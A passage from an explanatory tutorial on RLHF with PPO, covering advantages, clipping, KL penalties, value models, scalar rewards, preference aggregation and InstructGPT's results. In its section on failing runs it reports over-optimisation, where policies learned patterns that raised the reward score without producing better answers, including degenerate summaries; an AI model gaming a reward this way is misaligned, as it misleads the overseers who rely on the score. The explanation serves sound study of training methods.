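| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Value before it | Improvement δ | Advantage |
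|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.317 |
| Full stop | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.282 |
| End of answer | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.170 |

All three advantages are positive because the answer received a higher reward than the value model predicted. The first token has the largest advantage, even though it raised the expected reward least, because its advantage also includes most of the gains from later tokens.

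The parameter λ controls how much of this later credit reaches a token. With λ = 0, the advantages are the improvements alone, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.17, and any error in the value model's next prediction directly affects them. With λ = 1, each advantage is the total reward that followed minus the value, which gives 0.34, 0.29 and 0.17. These don't depend on later predictions, but they are fully exposed to chance in how the rest of the answer turned out. Raising λ between 0 and 1 reduces the error from later predictions but increases the error from chance.

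The program now uses these advantages to take several gradient steps on the policy. It also refits the value model by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and a target. In the version Zheng and colleagues describe, the target is the reward that followed, which is 0.94, 0.99 and 0.97 in the example. Against these targets, the old predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a mean squared error of 0.076. Many implementations instead add the advantage to the old value, giving targets of 0.92, 0.98 and 0.97.

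The program then discards the batch, and the updated policy writes the next one. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 answers over 500 iterations. There were about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each about eight times.

### Why PPO clips its steps

Generating answers is slow, so using each batch for only one small step would be wasteful. But the batch comes from the policy at the start of the iteration, so it represents the current policy less well after each step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that taking many steps on the same data with the ordinary policy gradient often causes "destructively large policy updates". An older method, trust region policy optimisation, prevents this by limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update, but it is relatively complicated.

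PPO uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its stored one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. Before the first step, every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as the ordinary policy gradient.

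In the example, the full stop has an advantage of 0.282, and the policy originally gave it a probability of 0.5. Suppose the clip range ε is 0.2 and a few steps have raised the probability to 0.65, so the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped product is 1.3 × 0.282 = 0.366 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.282 = 0.338. The minimum is 0.338, and it stays the same if the ratio rises further. The gradient for this token is therefore zero, so the token's term in the objective does not push the full stop's probability any higher.

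Now suppose the probability has fallen to 0.35, so the ratio is 0.7. This can happen because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update driven by other tokens can lower this one's probability. The unclipped product is 0.7 × 0.282 = 0.197 and the clipped one is 0.8 × 0.282 = 0.225. The minimum is now the unclipped product, which grows with the ratio, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the probability back up.

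For a token with a negative advantage, PPO stops pushing the token's probability down once the ratio falls below 0.8, but it can still correct a ratio that has risen above 1.2. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a single rule that keeps the gradient if the ratio is inside the range or has moved opposite to the direction the advantage favours.

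Clipping only removes a token's own gradient, so updates for other tokens can still carry its ratio further outside the range. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clip with a quadratic penalty that pulls the ratio back. They also point out that clipping has no effect if a program takes only one gradient step per batch, because all the ratios are still 1 then. InstructGPT's training went through each batch once but took a separate step on each of eight parts, so clipping could have an effect from the second part onwards.

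### The clip and the KL penalty measure different distances

Within each iteration, the clip limits how far PPO rewards the policy for moving from its starting point. The KL penalty depends on the policy's distance from a fixed reference model. Training needs both because many small steps can add up to a large change. If a token's probability rose by 20% in each of ten iterations, from 0.1 to 0.62, its ratio would stay within the clip range because it resets to 1 at the start of each iteration. Its log-ratio to the reference model, however, would grow from 0 to 1.8, assuming the two models agreed at first. With β = 0.1, the policy would then lose 0.18 points of reward each time it wrote that token.

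The names are easy to confuse because Schulman and colleagues also tested an alternative to clipping, a KL penalty that measured distance from the last iteration's policy. One version halved the penalty's coefficient if the update had been much smaller than intended and doubled it if the update had been much larger.

They compared these versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, running each version three times per task for a million time steps per run. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

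| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best self-adjusting KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |

Without a limit on the updates, the average score was worse than random, mainly because of a very low score on one task, a running robot called Half Cheetah. The table shows that some limit was essential in these experiments, and gives weaker evidence that clipping was the best one. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they controlled joints instead of writing text, so the results don't show how much clipping helps a language model.

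*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipping the ratio is too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, a negligible change, while one with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before clipping begins. The paper proposes divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which can limit the change in the probability itself.

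Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested both limits with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve. A sound algorithm should reach almost 100% on such an easy set. The reward rose and then collapsed with PPO's clip, but remained stable with DPPO. The reward came from checking final answers, so the test doesn't show that PPO would collapse with a reward model trained on human preferences.

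Çağatan and colleagues ran an RLHF experiment, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and using an algorithm that needs no value model. On Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to judge answers, the trained model scored 21.8 with clipping and 20.1 with their quadratic penalty. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6 before training to 47.0 with clipping, but only to 55.6 with the quadratic penalty.

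### InstructGPT's additional pretraining term

OpenAI's first RLHF experiments with GPT-3 made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\,y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

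$z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The new term rewards the policy for giving a high probability to this text, as in pretraining. At each step, the program calculated a PPO gradient and a pretraining gradient, multiplied the pretraining gradient by $c$ = 27.8 and added the two. It used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote. Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they mean by InstructGPT.

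PPO-ptx greatly reduced the drops in scores on standard tests, and labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the version without the extra term. Zheng and colleagues later found that PPO also lowered their model's scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and that mixing in pretraining data recovered much of the loss.

The extra term comes from neither human preferences nor the reward model, so InstructGPT's training did more than maximise a score. The formula for $\pi^*$ applies only to the part of the objective without this term.

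### Implementation details that matter

Two implementations of PPO can give very different results. These are the main settings for InstructGPT and for the reproduction by Huang and colleagues.

| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Answers per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 8, each on 64 answers | 4, each on the whole batch |
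| Total answers | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled. Otherwise, the same policy gives a token a different probability each time, which makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves the ratios away from 1 before any training has happened.

The reward model's score is also meaningful only at the token that marks the end of an answer, because the model was trained only at that token. If an answer reaches the length limit without this token, Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1. This teaches the policy to finish its answers only if finished answers usually score higher than −1, which is why the shift that gives demonstrations a mean score of 0 matters. Even with this shift, one complete summary in the paper's examples scored −3.4.

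The KL penalty seems to matter a lot, although not in every experiment. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that the penalty's coefficient and the batch size were the most important settings for stable training. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, a token-level penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 was critical and allowed much longer training. They contrast this with Anthropic, which used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw no significant effect. When they started PPO from a pretrained model without SFT, the model's language ability declined severely.

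Many programs rescale the scores or the advantages. Zheng and colleagues recommend subtracting the average from the scores, dividing by the standard deviation and cutting off extreme values. They found that dividing by the standard deviation alone did not help. Huang and colleagues tested a rescaling that left the average unchanged. It led to shorter summaries that did worse in evaluations by GPT-3.5, but among summaries of similar length, the rescaling made little difference.

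Rescaling the advantages is standard in training frameworks such as the open-source *OpenRLHF* (2024), but Qi and colleagues argue that it is a mistake. Suppose a policy is nearly optimal and three tokens have advantages of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, they become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Tiny differences that may be noise now cause large updates, and the first token becomes less likely even though it did slightly better than expected. In their test on easy problems, removing this step left the training reward about the same and improved results on problems outside the training set.

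### The value model is the fragile part

OpenAI started the value model as a copy of the reward model, and others followed. But a reward model isn't trained to score unfinished answers. In one example from Huang and colleagues, its output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end. A value model copied from it would predict a very low score near the start of this ordinary answer, so the early tokens would appear to have caused a large improvement.

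Zheng and colleagues found that initializing the value model from the reward model or the SFT model made little difference to the final result, but that training the value model on its own before PPO made the early stages more stable. This instability is worse when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes failures in this setting to a biased value model and also recommends training it in advance, on answers from a fixed SFT policy. *VAPO* (2025) does the same and reports that ordinary PPO led to lower performance and a collapse in answer length.

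Long answers also make λ important. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of a token 100 places before the last includes only 0.6% of the improvement at the last token. The advantages of early tokens then depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions rather than on the answer's score. As *VAPO* explains, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* uses λ = 0.95 for the policy but λ = 1 for the value model's targets, so that the value model learns from the actual reward and not from its own earlier predictions.

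Like *VAPO*, Qi and colleagues make the policy's λ depend on the length of the answer, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.4L)$ for $L$ tokens. This gives 0.975 for 100 tokens and 0.9975 for 1,000. In both cases, about 8% of the last improvement reaches the first token. Their own additions include restricting the value model's predictions to the range of possible rewards, because an ordinary network often predicted values outside it. When they trained a model on about 40,000 mathematical problems, their full method did better than training with an unrestricted value model and rescaled advantages. It also did better than a method that has no value model and compares 16 answers to each prompt.

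On math problems, the reward is 0 or 1, so its range is obvious. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range, so developers would have to cut off extreme scores before applying the same limit in RLHF. Many developers have responded to these difficulties more simply, by using algorithms without a value model.

### Signs of a failing run

Training loss and reward are the most obvious measurements, but they are poor guides to whether the answers are improving. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model with a basic version of PPO, the loss settled and the reward kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The policy had learned patterns that earned high scores without being good, a problem known as over-optimisation.

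They found three other measurements more informative: the KL divergence from the reference model, the average answer length and the perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about each token. It is 1 if the policy gives every token it writes a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. In the failed runs, the answers grew longer and the perplexity fell because the policy kept repeating a few patterns and gave their tokens high probabilities.

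Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model show how misleading the reward can be. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from the reward. The scores rose by more than this, so the total reward that PPO maximises still increased. But GPT-3.5 preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. When the researchers read the summaries, they found long strings of words with no spaces between them.

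Developers also watch the share of tokens the clip affects. In Çağatan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, this share rose as the program reused each batch more often. Training became unstable at about eight passes over the same answers and in most cases collapsed by 16. These runs used an algorithm that has the same clip as PPO but no value model.

Explained variance, a common measure of the value model, can also be misleading. It is 1 when the model's predictions match their targets perfectly. Qi and colleagues saw it rise almost to 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. With λ below 1, the targets partly consist of the value model's own earlier predictions, so the model can match them closely and still be wrong about the reward. When Qi and colleagues used the actual reward as the target, explained variance fell to a more believable level and training became more stable.

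## Why is this called optimising a single scalar reward, and what does the number leave out?

A scalar is a single number. A reward that gave an answer 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness would be a vector, or list of numbers. PPO needs a scalar because the advantage measures whether the reward was higher or lower than expected, and with two scores, one can be higher than expected while the other is lower. People and the reward model must therefore combine everything that matters about an answer into one number before PPO starts.

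### Where the judgement becomes a number

In InstructGPT, the labellers did most of the work of combining objectives when they ranked answers. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's burn. One answer is thorough but recommends butter, and another is correct but too short to be much use. A labeller may notice these strengths and faults, but the ranking records only which answer they preferred. For their evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and tick boxes for problems such as invented facts and harmful advice, but the reward model's loss depends only on the rankings.

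The reward model then outputs one number per answer. Its hidden vector contains thousands of values, some of which may well track accuracy or tone, but training adjusts the network only to predict the overall verdict.

Last comes the KL penalty. The token rewards in the "Paris." example are only parts of one total, the score minus this penalty.

PPO works the same way whatever the scalar means, whether it is a Bradley–Terry score, the output of a program that checks arithmetic or a count of the letter e. If the number leaves something out, that is because of how people and the reward model produced it.

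### How instructions set InstructGPT's trade-off

OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues describe the evaluation priorities as "what we really care about", but they didn't use them in training because that required difficult design decisions. A model that learns to refuse some requests may also refuse innocent ones, and the right level of caution depends on the application. For example, toxic text is harmful in a customer service chatbot but useful for building a toxicity detector.

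The finished model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When asked to write toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. OpenAI did not train a second model on labels with the priorities reversed, so nobody knows how much of this behaviour came from the labelling instructions. But those instructions fixed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and changing it would have required new labels because neither the reward model nor PPO had a setting for it.

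Under the evaluation instructions, labellers had to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness to reach a single verdict. They were told to usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer, but to choose the more helpful one if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. This exception did not apply in high-stakes areas such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

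### Preferences that go round in a circle

A rule like this can lead even a careful labeller to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For example, "much more helpful" might mean at least 3 points and "slightly less harmless" at most 1 point.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 8 |

B beats A because it is much more helpful and only slightly less harmless. C beats B for the same reason. But C is 2 points less harmless than A, so A beats C.

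A labeller who ranks all three answers at once cannot express a circular preference, but circles can still appear when developers pool the rankings. If a third of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Now suppose each of these majorities is 60% and every pair appears equally often in the data. Each answer wins 60% of the time against one rival and 40% against the other, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.693, while a table of the three percentages would have a loss of 0.673. With so small a difference, a developer watching the loss would hardly notice the cycle. If all three preferences were unanimous, the scores would still be equal and the model's loss still 0.693, but the table's loss would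 be 0. With equal scores, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the three answers.

Whether this is a defect depends on where the cycle came from. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, hold that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. On that view, little is lost if the cycle comes from one careless labeller. But a cycle in pooled data may accurately describe a group whose members are all coherent. Equal scores then hide that most people would prefer some other answer to whichever one the policy gives. Some later methods use such cycles directly by treating training as a game between policies.

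Cyclic preferences and multiple objectives are separate problems. *LEMUR* (2026) describes cycles as a property of the structure of preferences, not of the number of objectives. People can have cyclic preferences about humour alone, and a person can weigh helpfulness against harmlessness without any cycle.

### How a small majority can decide almost every answer

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than B's. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the optimal policy's odds of producing A rather than B are $e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1.

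| β | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT) | about 640 million to 1 | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the division among the raters, but at β = 0.1, the 40% who prefer B almost never get it. This may be the right result if the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible each time, but whoever sets β is choosing how to treat disagreement, and can do so without discussing it.

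The same score gap can also come from different kinds of disagreement. Perhaps 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or perhaps everybody finds the two answers almost equally good and picks A six times out of ten. Always answering A disappoints the same 40% every time in the first case, but makes little difference to anyone in the second.

InstructGPT's data rarely recorded disagreement over a particular pair because, to save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that matching the average labeller may be undesirable. They suggest, for example, that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to labellers from that group.

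### Equal scores for different reasons

Suppose the butter answer and the very short answer both score 0.8. If their KL penalties are also equal, PPO receives the same total reward for both, even though one needs a correction and the other needs more detail. The model can still learn to avoid butter, but only because similar answers without butter tend to score higher. If the average score falls from 1.0 to 0.8 during training, developers can't tell from that number alone whether the model has become less accurate or only less thorough.

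Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, give the example of a cybersecurity expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. A single score for the response doesn't show whether the model noticed the conflict between helpfulness and safety, asked whether the user was authorised or offered a safer alternative. The researchers wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement between legitimate points of view or missing information, and gave them to four current models. Only 13.7% of the responses fully met their criteria for handling the difficulty. This pilot was small, used synthetic prompts and didn't compare the models with ones trained on separate rewards, so it doesn't show that scalar rewards caused the failures.

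### Raters with hidden differences

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer, but normally not who compared the answers or which instructions that person followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It proves that, when there is hidden context, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for every rival they beat on each ballot.

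We can see why from the loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, with 0.5 for an answer against itself. When the loss is at its minimum, the predicted win rates of each answer add up to its actual win rates:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of the score $r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with a larger sum on the right must have a higher score. That sum is the Borda count multiplied by the number of answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only approximately.

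A Borda count can differ from average utility, the average benefit of an answer to users, because comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and value an answer that omits the grant at 1 and one that mentions it at 0. The other 20% value the omission at 0 and the mention at 10. Mentioning the grant has an average utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while omitting it has an average of 0.8. But 80% of comparisons favour the omission, so its score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4 points.

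The score can also be wrong when the majority and average utility favour the same answer in every pair. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

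A majority prefers A to each of the others. If the larger group values the three answers at 10, 5 and 0, and the smaller group at 0, 2 and 1, A also has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 3.8 for B and 0.4 for C. But B gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to C. Without C in the dataset, A would have led B by 0.405. A score can therefore depend on which other answers people compared.

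Raters who understand this may have a reason to lie. If the 60% in the example falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would get the highest score. This weakness of Borda count is well known in voting theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't report raters lying in this way.

The problem disappears if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the utility of every answer, because the scores then rank answers by average utility. This might be true of labellers who have the same preferences but make random mistakes. It isn't true of the students, because family income has a much larger effect on how they value information about the grant than on how they value most other information.

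Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be useful, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. A person who values A at 10 and B at 0 makes the same choice as someone who values them at 1 and 0. Pairwise methods that use the same labels have this limit too, even without a reward model.

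Multiple objectives can also be a form of hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people compared some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested these models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
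|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model with one score for both objectives scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. Harmful answers to these prompts are often more helpful in the narrow sense, because the safe answer refuses the request. The last two rows come from a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by a value near the bottom of their range lowered the rank of answers that were good on one objective and bad on the other, although the model was trained without information about which objective each label came from.

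The researchers tested only how the reward models ranked answers, without training a policy. But the cautious score in the last row is also a single number, so a developer could use it as the reward in PPO without changing the algorithm.

### Can a scalar represent any goal?

The debate about scalar rewards extends beyond language models. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. Slides from a McGill University course present the paper as a thought experiment and describe rewards as a flexible way to represent goals, such as winning for a Go-playing program or cleanliness for a kitchen robot.

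In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to a passage in which Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. A weighted combination can miss a good compromise. Suppose three answers score (8, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 8) for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise always totals 4, while the other two average 5, so at least one of them beats it. But a reward equal to the lower of the two scores gives the compromise 4 and the others 2. That reward is also a scalar, so the objection applies only to weighted sums.

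Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument about strict priorities. If harmlessness always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties, and both are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the scalar 11 × harmlessness + helpfulness ranks all individual answers correctly, but it fails when there is risk. A policy that always scores 10 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness gets 110. A policy that always scores 10 for helpfulness, but has a 1% chance of scoring 9 for harmlessness instead of 10, gets 119.89 on average. The second policy gets the higher reward, although someone who gave expected harmlessness strict priority would reject it. A larger weight on harmlessness only reduces the size of the risk at which this happens.

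Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that a system that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change and can report which trade-off it made. A system with one reward can report only that its action maximised that reward. They also think several rewards are easier to specify than one that captures everything, and believe that maximising a single reward would make very capable AI less safe. They report no experiment that tests these claims.

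Bowling and colleagues studied the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Under their interpretation, the claim holds if and only if preferences satisfy five conditions. The table below states these conditions informally, using answers as the outcomes where possible.

| Condition | Meaning | A preference that violates it |
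|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Either one answer is better or they are equally good | Two values, such as justice and mercy, are impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A cycle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is preferable | A limit on the overall rate of harmful answers |
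| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priority for harmlessness |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two sequences multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor | Two steps should differ, but it doesn't matter which comes first |

The last condition ensures that each reward can be calculated from the most recent step alone. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks. RLHF largely avoids this problem because its reward model scores the prompt and the complete answer together. According to Bowling and colleagues, the first four conditions are enough when the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

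Completeness is a strong assumption because it requires that any two options can be ranked or judged equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis gives up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. OpenAI's evaluation instructions told labellers to mark answers as tied when they couldn't tell which of two faults was more harmful. In the data, these ties look the same as ties between answers judged equally good.

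The violation most relevant to language models is a limit on the rate of harm. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that does harm at most 1% of the time. Answer X scores 10 for helpfulness but does harm in 2% of cases, while answer Y scores 4 and never does harm. The best policy gives each answer half the time, for an average helpfulness of 7 and a harm rate of 1%. If the reward deducts 300 points for each case of harm, X and Y both earn 4 on average, so always giving X earns as much as the mixture. With any other deduction, one answer earns more, and the policy with the highest reward always gives that answer. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that a goal with a limit may require a random policy, whereas a scalar reward always has an optimal policy that isn't random.

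The KL penalty changes this result because it favours mixtures that resemble the reference model. In the example, it could produce exactly the right mixture if the reference model already gave each answer half the time. But the harm rate would then depend on the reference model, β and the deduction, so the developer would have to adjust the training until the rate was 1%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest instead maximising the reward model's score subject to an explicit limit on harmful behaviour.

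### One number, a weighted sum, or one standard for everyone

The best defence of scalar rewards is that somebody eventually has to decide which answer is better. There are only finitely many answers up to a given length, so if a person can rank them all consistently, we can give each one a scalar reward based on its position in the ranking, however many objectives the person considered. If the person's attitudes to risk also satisfy the independence and continuity axioms, we can choose the rewards so that their expected value represents those attitudes.

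Having several objectives doesn't rule out a scalar reward, but this defence works only if the trade-off between them is already settled. OpenAI changed its priorities between training and evaluation, and its labellers disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons. Even when a suitable scalar exists, fitting scores to pooled comparisons may produce a different one.

Arguments about scalar rewards often mix three different claims: that the reward is one number, that it is a weighted sum, and that it is the same for everyone. Bao and colleagues, for example, write that scalar methods combine values in a weighted sum, where a high score on one objective can hide a serious violation of another. This is a fair objection to weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be one. It could give every answer with a serious violation a score of −10, however helpful the answer was.

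InstructGPT's reward was a single number from a reward model trained on overall verdicts. There were no separate scores to combine, so its developers did not calculate the reward as a weighted sum. Other methods use several reward models and often combine their scores with weights.

*EvoIdeator* (2026), a system for generating scientific ideas, bases its scalar reward on a checklist of five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of items it meets. This rule is meant to stop secondary items from diluting the primary ones. Taken literally, however, it gives a reward of 7 to an idea that meets only three primary items but all the secondary ones, and a reward of 5 to an idea that meets all nine. Using this reward in PPO would push the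 policy towards the worse idea.

InstructGPT's reward was also the same for everyone, because the reward model's input did not include who the user was. But a scalar reward can depend on the user. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* points out that priorities can vary with context if the context is part of the situation, which for a language model means including the context in the prompt. A reward model could then give the same explanation of drug doses a high score when the prompt identifies the user as a doctor and a low score when it identifies the user as a child.

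Ouyang and colleagues suggest a similar solution for groups that disagree, with models that adapt to each group's preferences. They add that such models might still affect people outside the group, and that somebody would have to decide whose preferences to include and how to ensure that every group can be represented or opt out.

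## What did PPO on a learned score achieve, and where does it fail?

People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and reinforcement learning accounted for a good part of the improvement. But a reward model only approximates people's judgement, so if PPO trains a policy against it for long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

### What InstructGPT achieved

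Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They mostly compared the models with a fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tested on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and found similar results.

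| Opponent of the 175B InstructGPT | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen introductory prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of language tasks | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79 ± 4% |

The famous result in the first row measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The third row is better evidence of PPO's effect, because InstructGPT started from an SFT model.

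Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Following instructions mattered more to them than anything GPT-3 gained from its greater size, so their preference doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

InstructGPT also invented fewer facts. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is less clear. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section describes the improvement as small and significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did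 slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as many without this request. It was about as biased as GPT-3, and more biased when told to be respectful. The researchers measured bias by checking whether the model gave the same probability to two sentences that differed in, for example, a person's gender.

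The additional pretraining term did not remove all the losses on standard tests. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, but still trailed it on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient was a worse solution because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

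Such losses don't always occur. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic also used PPO on a learned score, without a pretraining term. Their small models got worse at standard tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. Their tests and starting models differed from OpenAI's, so we can't tell from this comparison which choice explains the different results.

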